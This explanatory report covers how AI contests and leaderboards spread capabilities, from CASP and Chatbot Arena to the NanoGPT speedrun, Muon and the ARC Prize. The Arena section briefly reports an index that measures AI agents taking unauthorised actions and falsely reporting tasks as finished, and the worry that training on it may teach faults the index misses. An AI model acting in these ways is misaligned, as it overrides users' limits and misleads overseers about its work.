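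This second explanation has some support. DeepMind also won CASP in 2018, with the first AlphaFold, and did not release its full code. By 2020 other groups had substantially passed that program's performance, and some had put programs as good as it on public servers. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite this as a reason to think the delay with AlphaFold 2 "may not have been critical". They also point out that the 2018 program built directly on ideas from other CASP contestants, and that those contestants together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, though split among many competing groups.

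In 2020 AlphaFold 2 led the other groups by more than 20 points on the hardest proteins, which is the difference between a roughly correct fold and a structure that is right in most details. Many researchers had also expected the last step to come from another method. In 2008 CASP had added a category for refining predictions with simulated physics, on the assumption that learning from data could never reach atomic accuracy by itself. AlphaFold 2 showed that this assumption was wrong, which must have saved rivals some years of less useful work. The field took up to two years to overtake the first AlphaFold, but the Baker group closed much of the larger gap to AlphaFold 2 in under six months.

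The group that built RoseTTAFold had more information than DeepMind's score, though. It tried combinations of the five features described in DeepMind's talk, so the outline of the method probably contributed much to its success. The first AlphaFold doesn't show what other groups could do with a score alone either, because DeepMind explained more of its method at the 2018 conference than it did in 2020.

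AlphaFold 3 comes closer to such a test. In October 2023, six months before the paper, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published scores for an unfinished version without explaining how it worked. The Baker group released a program for the same kinds of molecules in March 2024. The release supports the view that others were already working on the problem, but the program was clearly less accurate. No freely downloadable program seems to have matched the scores until Chai-1, ten months after the scores and four months after the paper. At CASP16, in the summer of 2024, the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 for comparison, and it comfortably beat every contestant at placing small molecules. The best contestant did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on single proteins, where everybody had been able to use AlphaFold 2's code for three years.

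A convincing result gets capable groups to start work and shows them which approach is worth the effort, but they seem to catch up quickly only once they also have an outline of the method. That is a narrower claim than RoseTTAFold suggests. A few months is too short to rule out that a score alone would eventually have been enough. Imitators also had a public database of the measured structures needed for training, which other fields may lack. Laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures, and in 2024 deep-learning programs for predicting them still did no better than traditional ones. If IsoDDE's lead comes from private data, its published scores will help rivals much less than AlphaFold 2's did.

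For a dual-use method, withholding the code after describing the approach would have given defenders about four to six months against the strongest groups, but the makers of secure meeting rooms in the Clear Speech example needed 15 months. Less expert users had to wait for a released program, but it could come from a group other than DeepMind, and DeepMind had no say over the terms on which Chai Discovery or the MIT group gave theirs away.

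## Chatbot Arena: a ranking without published methods

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, does not ask for any account of a model's method, whereas CASP asks for at least a short abstract from anyone who wants recognition. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena. A visitor to its website types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

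A model can appear in the ranking only if its maker lets the public use it. As of October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a model to be available as downloadable parameters, through a paid API, or in an app such as ChatGPT, and to stay available for at least 30 days. Rivals can query a top-ranked model as much as they like, but they learn how it works only if its maker chooses to explain.

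The ranking still gives every company the same valuable target. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that investors were judging billions of dollars of spending by the Arena's scores. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took the lead the next day.

### From votes to scores

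Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor *i* a positive strength π and assumes that

chance that *i* beats *j* = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 75% of its votes against C. If C's strength is 1, B's must be 3, because 3 / (3 + 1) is 75%. A's must be 4.5, because 4.5 / (4.5 + 3) is 60%. A should beat C about 82% of the time (4.5 / 5.5), even if no one has compared the two directly. Arena reports strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a tenfold difference in strength equals 400 points. On that scale, A is about 70 points ahead of B and 261 ahead of C.

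Voters respond to an answer's style and position as well as its quality. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a version of the score that removes the estimated effect of an answer's length, headings, bold type and lists on votes. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company also began correcting for voters' tendency to prefer the answer on the left in battles that start in the middle of a conversation.

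Uneven vote counts are another difficulty. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a newcomer could look stronger than it was. The ranking code that LMArena later published adjusts for models with fewer comparisons.

### Choosing the best of many variants

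In April 2025 the site's operators announced that Meta had entered a different version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model from the one people could download. Meta had customised its entry to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the downloadable version to the site and tightened their rules.

Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had privately tested many other versions. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models in the ranking. They examined about two million battles involving 243 models. To find private entries, they collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google, one to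 the start-up Reka and none to any university. Models sometimes misidentify themselves, so these counts are approximate.

Private testing can raise a published score even if the variants are all equally good. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. With about 1,200 votes each, luck typically moves a score by about 10 points, so the copies might get 1184, 1190, 1193, 1196, 1199, 1201, 1204, 1207, 1211 and 1215. The company publishes the 1215 and withdraws the rest. Its model now ranks above a rival's better model, which was entered once and got its true score of 1210. On average, the best of ten copies scores about 15 points too high.

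Singh and her colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the live Arena site. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the gap was within the expected margin of error. That is correct, but a company that can publish only its higher score still gains those places by chance.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimate in one passage that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that these figures depend almost entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. In the operators' simulation, the best of 50 identical entries gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes each. The gain from luck also shrinks as new users vote. In the example above,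 another 1,200 votes would bring the published score down to about 1208, and the rival would overtake it.

The operators have the stronger argument about luck. But real variants differ, and choosing the one that voters like best can bring a larger and more lasting gain than luck does. Two versions of a bigger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. The operators see this selection as a benefit, since a good test should help a company find its best model. The Llama 4 episode shows the risk that the version Arena's voters prefer may not be the one the company gives its customers.

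### Who receives the data

Netflix gave every contestant the same 100 million ratings, and ImageNet's organisers gave every team the same labelled pictures. On Arena, a company that runs its own model sees every question visitors ask it, so companies whose models appear more often collect more data. Singh and colleagues estimated each company's share of the battles between January 2024 and March 2025.

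| Models | Share of data |
|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI | 20.4% |
| of which Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and that the lower figure of about 9% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The last two rows add up to 38.6%, so the researchers' own estimate is close to Arena's. But the share of battles probably overstates how much data makers of open models received. When another firm hosted their model, they often had only the public data, or could request 20% of the data from their model's battles.

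Arena's choices contributed to the inequality. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no Reka model ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena explained that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it gives more data to companies that are already ahead. Companies also receive more data when they test private variants. Cohere collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant on the site and 19.4% with three.

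To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. They kept the amount of training the same and varied only the proportion of examples from Arena battles. They compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

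| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but its knowledge of academic subjects did not improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the training made the model better at Arena rather than better in general. Repeated questions may be part of the reason, as 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 came up again word for word in January.

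Arena replied that a fixed set of questions scored by a computer could not show a 112% gain in its own ranking, which uses human votes. ArenaHard's results agree closely with Arena's when researchers compare different models, but a model trained on Arena data might learn to give answers that the computer judge rates higher than people would. MMLU is also a poor test of the researchers' conclusion, because a model could become much more helpful in conversation without knowing any more chemistry or law. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps a model answer the kinds of question Arena's visitors ask, but weaker evidence that the improvement is worthless elsewhere.

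A public ranking can therefore give every company the same target while the leading companies get most of the data that helps to reach it. How much this has widened their lead is uncertain. Nobody outside the large companies knows how they used the data, and OpenAI and Google already have enormous numbers of conversations from their own chatbots. Arena adds people's direct comparisons with rival products, which those conversations lack. A small developer with few users of its own would probably gain more from an equal share of Arena's data than the leaders would lose.

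Arena regularly publishes some of its conversations and votes, including a set of about 140,000 battles in July 2025. Anyone can download these and the ranking code without entering a model. But the public releases are smaller and come later than the data a company sees through its own connection, and the questions visitors ask keep changing. The share of questions in English, for example, fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025.

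### The reply and the new rules

Singh and colleagues had called private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its rules had been public for over a year. In March 2024, LMSYS had announced that companies could test unreleased models anonymously, see the results in private and receive up to 20% of the votes (LMSYS, 2024). But the announcement described testing a single model, and it was only in its reply that Arena promised to say explicitly that companies could test several variants at once. Arena also said that any company could do so if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year, more than for OpenAI.

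The researchers asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, to limit each company to perhaps three at a time, and to remove open and proprietary models at equal rates. They also wanted a full list of removals, because they found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing while the official list named only 47. A model that no longer appears keeps a score based on old questions, which can distort the scores of the models it was compared with.

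Arena accepted the public list but handled selection differently. It first promised to mark a company's score as provisional if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the mark until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. In September 2025 it extended the warning, now labelled "preliminary", to every model it had tested anonymously. A company that wants a score before a model's official launch must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

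Under the October 2026 rules, companies can still test several variants and keep the results of unsuccessful ones private. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model. Arena shares conversations from these tests with the models' makers "to help them improve their models", so the use that worried Singh and colleagues is now a stated purpose. The new label deals fairly well with lucky scores, which fresh votes will correct, but it doesn't address unequal access to data.

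### Arena as a business in late 2026

In September 2025 LMArena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its annualised revenue was $30 million in January 2026 and had reached $100 million by June. In October it raised $200 million from a group led by the investment firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, at a valuation of $3.1 billion, nearly double its January valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

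Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, but its customers include companies it ranks. The National Bureau of Standards, which scored DARPA's speech tests, had no such customers. Arena publishes its code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations. They can't check the private tests because, according to Singh and colleagues, Arena removes battles from those tests from the data it releases.

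In July 2026, Arena's *Product Changelog* announced AutoEvals, a product that ranks models using programs trained on millions of Arena votes to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers routinely use such programs to train chatbots, so access to one could be as valuable to a company as access to the votes themselves.

Arena added a safety ranking, the Alignment Index, in October 2026. It uses records of AI agents working for real users to measure how often they take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that a task is finished. OpenAI models took several of the top places in the first results, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). A model that does badly on the index can still lead Arena's other rankings. Because the results are public, companies have a reason to reduce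 these faults, but a company that trains its models on the same measures might only teach them to commit faults that Arena fails to detect.

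## The NanoGPT speedrun: from a hobby leaderboard to large language models

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants publish their programs for anyone to download, so rivals can see how they got their results. By comparison, a new leader on Chatbot Arena shows rivals what is possible, but not how its maker did it. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, started the speedrun in 2024 and offers no prize money. That October he used it to introduce Muon, a training method that has since spread to some of the largest open-weight models.

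### From 45 minutes to under three

In May 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a program that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, in 45 minutes. It ran on eight H100s, Nvidia chips that AI companies use for training. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) turned this into a contest to find the fastest way to train a model on eight H100s until it predicts unseen text as well as Karpathy's did.

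The measure is the loss, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The target is 3.28, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 27. All contestants use the same text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, but they can change almost anything else, including the design of the network. Because luck affects each run, they must supply logs from enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The test text is public, so some records may partly reflect small adjustments that happen to suit it.

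| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's program |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better settings for the old training method |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 minutes | Improvements to Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Changes to the network's design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A faster way of handling long stretches of text |
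| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Many small changes |

Muon made training about 1.4 times as fast, part of an overall 15-fold speed-up. Jordan set most of the early records, alone or with one partner, and others soon joined in. The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when it began to fall again. By May 2026 it was 81.2 seconds, according to djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

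### How Muon works

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. At each step, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, scales the change to each parameter separately. But most of the parameters belong to matrices, and Muon calculates the change to each matrix as a whole.

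Muon first adds the new gradient *G* to a fading total of earlier ones, called the momentum:

*M* = μ × previous *M* + *G*

With μ at 0.95, for example, a gradient's influence falls by 5% each step. Random variations tend to cancel out, while changes that keep pointing the same way build up.

Muon then replaces *M* with a nearby orthogonal matrix. Most matrices stretch some inputs more than others, but a square orthogonal matrix leaves the length of every input unchanged. Any matrix can be written as *M* = *USV*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are orthogonal and *S* contains the amounts of stretching, called singular values. The nearest orthogonal matrix is *UV*ᵀ. Finding *U* and *V* exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon uses a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. The program divides *M* by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, calls the result *X*,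 and applies this formula five times:

new *X* = 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

The formula leaves *U* and *V* alone and turns each singular value *s* into 3.4445*s* − 4.7750*s*³ + 2.0315*s*⁵. Finally, Muon changes the weight matrix *W*:

new *W* = *W* − η*X*

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose *M* has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It turns the input (1, 1) into (9, 9), a stretch of 9, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, a stretch of 1. An ordinary update would therefore change the layer's response to the first kind of input nine times as much as its response to the second. The nearest orthogonal matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and stretches both inputs equally. To approximate this matrix, Muon divides *M* by √(25 + 16 + 16 + 25), or about 9.06, and then applies the formula.

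| Newton–Schulz steps | Larger singular value at the start | Smaller singular value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

After five steps, *X* has the rows (0.73, −0.02) and (−0.02, 0.73), and the nine-to-one imbalance is nearly gone. The values keep moving around 1 without converging to it. Jordan chose the three coefficients to raise small values quickly, and found that the remaining error did not hurt training.

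A few directions dominate most ordinary updates, and Jordan guesses that evening them out helps because it lets the network learn more from rare patterns. The extra arithmetic is small, about 0.7% of the total in the late 2024 speedrun.

### What the contest added to an old idea

Researchers had published optimizers that orthogonalise updates in 2015 and 2022, but few people used them. In the 2022 paper's best experiment, a well-tuned standard method did better than the new optimizer. Jordan got the idea of using Newton–Schulz from a draft by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and worked out many of the details in an earlier image-classification speedrun.

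The contest helped Jordan show that Muon worked. Papers on new optimizers often compare them with a badly tuned AdamW, a case of what Stolovitzky and colleagues call the self-assessment trap. In a speedrun, anyone who thinks AdamW can do as well can put it back and try to take the record. The next dozen records, set by seven people, all kept Muon. This is strong evidence that Muon works for small models, but Jordan listed as an open question whether it would work for models with tens of billions of parameters.

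### How long adoption took

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, answered much of that question on 24 February 2025 with *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. Its researchers reported that Muon used computing power about twice as efficiently as AdamW. Moonshot used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, and then the much larger Kimi K2. Varun Srivastava, a speedrun contestant who posts as varunneal, names GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as another large 2025 model trained with Muon. The months for the Kimi and GLM-5 reports below come from the reference lists of *Muon-LoGo* (2026) and *AMUSE* (2026), two later papers on optimizers.

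| Publication | Date | Months after Muon's first record |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's scaling study | 24 February 2025 | Just under 5 |
| Kimi K2 report | July 2025 | 9 |
| GLM-5 report | February 2026 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4 report | June 2026 | 20 |
| Kimi K3 report | July 2026 | 21 |

Developers choose an optimizer before they start training, so the decisions came earlier than these dates. Moonshot must have chosen Muon for Kimi K2 well before July 2025.

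The technical reports also leave little doubt about where the method came from. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek credits both Jordan and Moonshot. The company used Muon for most parts of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, about 13,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. DeepSeek applies ten Newton–Schulz steps. The first eight use exactly the same three coefficients as the speedrun, and the last two use others that bring the singular values very close to 1.

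### What had to change before Muon worked at scale

Moonshot found that plain Muon learned faster than AdamW at first, but that some weights grew too large over a long training run. It added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, by 0.002% at DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main settings. The speedrun didn't need weight decay at first because its runs were so short, and ordinary weight decay made its results worse.

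Moonshot also changed the size of the updates. In an orthogonal matrix with *n* rows and *n* columns, the squares of the *n*² entries add up to *n*, so a typical entry is about 1/√*n*. That is 0.1 for a matrix 100 wide but only 0.01 for one 10,000 wide, which means that parameters in large matrices change less at each step. Moonshot multiplies the update by √*n* to cancel this effect, and by 0.2 to match the usual size of AdamW's updates. The rule for a matrix with *n* rows and *m* columns becomes

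new *W* = (1 − ηλ)*W* − η × 0.2 × √max(*n*, *m*) × *X*

where λ sets the weight decay. Developers can then reuse learning rates that they have already tuned for AdamW. Kimi K2 also used 0.2, and DeepSeek-V4 used 0.18, according to *MeqMuon* (2026).

Another problem arose in attention, where a language model scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one. Under Muon these scores can grow until training becomes unstable. For Kimi K2, Moonshot developed a variant called MuonClip, which limits them. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists MuonClip among the options in current training software. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model trained with Muon, describes how the limit works. After each update, the program checks the highest score in each attention head, one of several parallel parts of a layer. The score is the product of two quantities,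 each produced by its own matrix. If the limit is 100 and a head reaches 400, the program halves both matrices, which brings the score back to 100. DeepSeek-V4 avoids the problem by normalising the two quantities before multiplying them. The speedrun had done something similar since October 2024, so its contestants may never have seen the scores grow.

Large training runs also split individual matrices across many chips. AdamW can work on the pieces separately, but Newton–Schulz needs the whole matrix. DeepSeek assigned complete matrices to chips with a packing algorithm, which typically required less than 10% extra memory. NVIDIA built similar methods into Megatron Core, its open-source library for training large models. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's.

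These additions took money and engineers that hobbyists did not have. But once Moonshot published its first two, other developers could build on them. DeepSeek's update rule has the same form as Moonshot's.

Later refinements have moved between laboratories and the speedrun. GLM-5's developers orthogonalised each attention head separately, and *When and Why Grouping Attention Heads Accelerates Muon Optimization* (2026) reports that a speedrun record applied a similar idea to pairs of heads. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes orthogonalising each head separately, citing GLM-5 and Kimi K3 in support.

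### How much Muon saves

Moonshot's estimate of a twofold gain has some independent support. *Muon* (2025) tested other network designs and found that Muon needed 48–52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same loss. *Systematic Evaluation of Deep Learning Optimizers Reveals Limited Speedup Over AdamW*, by fzliu, summarises a less favourable comparison of ten optimizers. With equal tuning, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW on models with 1.2 billion parameters, and the advantage shrank as models grew.

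If the advantage kept shrinking at that rate, developers would have little reason to use Muon on a model a thousand times larger. Several who pay for their own computing power have done so anyway, which suggests that they benefit from it. But DeepSeek also valued Muon for making training more stable, so adoption does not confirm the twofold figure.

*On MUON optimization* (2026) reports that Muon and its variants are heavily overrepresented among the highest-scoring models whose developers have disclosed their optimizer. Many leading companies do not disclose theirs, so it is unclear how common Muon is among the most capable closed models.

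The speedrun has also made small models cheaper to train. In January 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's announcement that a model better than the original GPT-2 now cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Karpathy wrote that many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun.

### Parameter Golf

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a similar contest, Parameter Golf, which limited the size of the model as well as the training time. The code and trained parameters together could take up at most 16 megabytes. The smallest GPT-2 would need about 250 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training could last up to ten minutes on eight H100s, and *Record submissions*, a guide to the rules, allows another ten minutes for testing. The score was the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen FineWeb text. A new record had to beat the old one by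 a set margin, so luck alone would rarely be enough.

OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. OpenAI's published terms give a shorter period of just over six weeks, from 18 March to 30 April, and the company does not explain the difference. A simple baseline program scored 1.22 bits per byte, and the best entry in a separate track for experimental ideas reached 1.12. OpenAI checked that each entry on the main leaderboard was a record when its author submitted it, but the report does not give the final winning score.

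Contestants had to release their code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it, even commercially. Besides research, OpenAI was interested in recruitment. The terms let it use contestants' data to consider them for jobs, and it later described the contest as a useful way to find talent. Runpod, a cloud computing company, provided $1 million of computing power so that people without their own chips could take part.

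At least one technique then passed from this contest to the speedrun. The technique, called XSA, removes the part of each token's attention output that repeats information the network already has about that token. It came from a research paper, and a Parameter Golf contestant adapted it for an entry that OpenAI later singled out. djdumpling and two classmates at Yale noticed it on the leaderboard and tried it in the speedrun. A direct copy narrowly missed the target loss, so they let the network learn how much to remove in each attention head. This version changed about 15 lines of code and allowed them to cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410, which set the record of 81.2 seconds.

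### AI agents as contestants and copiers

The Parameter Golf terms excluded entries "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means". Yet OpenAI says the vast majority of contestants mentioned using AI coding agents, which are programs that write and test code with little supervision. In practice, OpenAI must have allowed agents as long as a person submitted the entry.

Agents made it easier to enter the contest and test unusual ideas. Many of them made small changes to the leading entries, so good ideas spread quickly and improved along the way. But when an entry broke the rules and scored very well, other agents sometimes copied it and built on it. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of submissions, more than its staff could check, so it built an AI agent to flag entries for human review. Open code had produced similar copying in Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, but people there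 had to read each program themselves. An agent can copy a leading entry in minutes, and a misleading score can waste many people's computing time before an organiser removes it.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows in more detail how agents use public work. For two weeks, the company let two agents, Claude Code and Codex, search for a better optimizer in a separate track of the speedrun. This track fixes the network and the data and counts training steps instead of time. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using around 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

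That is an improvement of only 2%, and people at Prime Intellect intervened about 100 times. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, most of which came from human contestants' public code. In one phase, when the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Claude Code found one of the most useful methods, Contra-Muon, only after a restart, when it fetched the latest public submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during long runs.

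The trial used spring 2026 models and a setup that Prime Intellect itself considered rough. In June the AI company Recursive used AI-driven research to cut the main speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, according to a social media post relayed by Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026). The agents' limited originality may not matter much for the spread of capabilities, because a contestant who publishes an improvement now also supplies it to programs that can test it in thousands of combinations.

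### The dispute over publishing improvements

In autumn 2025 Larry Dial, who had set several speedrun records, described 16 recent improvements in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Many of the improvements had previously appeared only in the contest's code. One reader objected that the forum should not advance open research into AI capabilities for its own sake, even trivially, and that a better post therefore did more harm. Another reader, who followed such research closely but avoided writing about it online, argued that if everyone did the same, AI would advance only when that was a good idea.

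Dial replied that most of the improvements were simple and came from someone who had studied language models for six months in their spare time. Laboratories were surely well ahead, Dial argued, so worrying about the post was like asking whether a school chemistry lesson would lead to nuclear weapons. Other readers pointed out that any competent laboratory would already know about such a famous contest, and that the results help people forecast AI progress. One thought biology a better comparison than chemistry, because a bright beginner can still find something new in a wide and shallow field. This reader considered the speedrun itself fairly harmless, but advised contestants to notice when they had found something a leading laboratory might use.

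Muon's history counts against Dial's claim that laboratories are well ahead. Moonshot and DeepSeek had large research teams, yet both took the method from a public leaderboard. They probably would not have done so if they already had something better. The claim could still be true of the companies that keep their optimizers secret.

Dial's view is better supported for the particular improvements in the post. Contestants took one of them, Polar Express, from a published research paper and used it as a more accurate replacement for the Newton–Schulz formula. DeepSeek-V4's report, released in June 2026, still describes Jordan's original coefficients. Several other improvements saved time only on that network or those eight chips. The speedrun passed 80 records in its first two years, and Muon is the only technique from it with such a well-documented route into very large models.

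It is harder to judge whether keeping Muon secret would have made much difference. All the mathematics was already public, and Bernstein and Newhouse were working on closely related ideas. But orthogonalised updates had attracted little interest for nine years, and Moonshot began its study by citing Muon's strong results on small models. The contest probably brought adoption forward, perhaps by a year or more. The effect on AI progress depends on whether Muon's true advantage is closer to 2 times or 1.1 times.

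Withholding results, as some readers wanted, would have meant holding back dozens of minor tricks to delay one important method, Muon. The narrower advice, to watch for results that a leading laboratory might use, would have identified Muon almost immediately, because it beat the industry's standard optimizer and Jordan was soon asking whether it would work on much larger models. But contestants submit their code in public, so laboratories can already read it by the time anyone else can ask whether a method will work on larger models.

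## The ARC Prize: money in return for open release

Speedrun contestants publish their code and earn only a place in the list of records, whereas the ARC Prize offers money. François Chollet, an AI researcher, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched the contest in 2024 with a prize pool of $1 million. A team must make its code public before it can collect any of the money. By 2026 the pool had grown to $2 million, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the contest's newest test.

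The organisers openly want AI to advance faster. ARC Prize lists three goals for 2026: to get more researchers exploring new ideas, to make open-source progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and to "accelerate the discovery of AGI". Chollet defines AGI as a system that can efficiently learn new skills and solve problems that nobody designed or trained it to solve. On its 2025 contest page, ARC Prize argues that publishing solutions serves "collective advancement, ensuring AGI benefits all of humanity". Contestants receive prize money, computing power and publicity in exchange.

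### Puzzles, games and a fixed budget

Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019. Each usually shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an easy puzzle, the first grid might contain several shapes, and the second only the largest of them, redrawn in red. The solver then gets a new grid and has at most two attempts to produce the matching second grid, with every cell correct. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colours. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a program cannot succeed by storing answers. The rules require only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting.

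ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved each puzzle. Individuals get about 60% right on average, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports May 2025 scores of 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 and 2.5% for the winner of the 2024 contest, both too low to distinguish from luck.

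ARC-AGI-3, which opened in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of legal moves, but no rules or stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to find out by experiment what the moves do and what counts as winning. The score compares the player's number of moves on each level with that of people playing for the first time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline keeps only 25% of the credit.

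ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden test sets of 120 puzzles each. Scores on the semi-private set determine the leaderboard during the contest. ARC Prize also uses this set to test commercial models through their makers' servers, so some of it may have leaked. The private set, which decides the prizes, never leaves the organisers' control, so contestants' programs run without internet access and cannot use models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

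A program gets twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 chips to work through both sets. In 2025 ARC Prize valued this computing time at about $50, or roughly 20 cents a puzzle. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) calculates that Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can write about 21 million tokens in twelve hours on these chips, or 62,000 for each grid it has to fill. That is enough for one long attempt at every grid but not two. On the ARC-AGI-3 track, programs get a single larger chip for nine hours.

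### Publish first, then see the score

The disclosure rule requires contestants to put all the code and methods they write themselves in the public domain or under a licence that is nearly as permissive. Anything they take from others must at least have an open-source licence that allows sharing.

In 2024 a team could see its result before deciding whether to publish. MindsAI had the highest score that year, 55.5%, but kept its method secret and gave up the prize. First prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Since 2025 contestants have had to publish their code before they learn their scores on the private set. MindsAI entered again that year, published its code and came third. One team's change of mind is weak evidence, but MindsAI behaved in 2024 as the inventors who avoided the Royal Society of Arts had done, and the stricter rule didn't stop it from entering the next year.

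### Three years of results

The 2024 figures come from ARC Prize (2024) and the 2025 figures from ARC Prize (2025). The 2026 figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a press account of the results the organisers announced on 4 December.

| Year | Test | Teams | Entries | Papers | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 | 55.5% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 | 24.03% |
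| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 8,466 on both tracks | 98,208 on both tracks | 708 | 91.25% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | | | | 72.56% |

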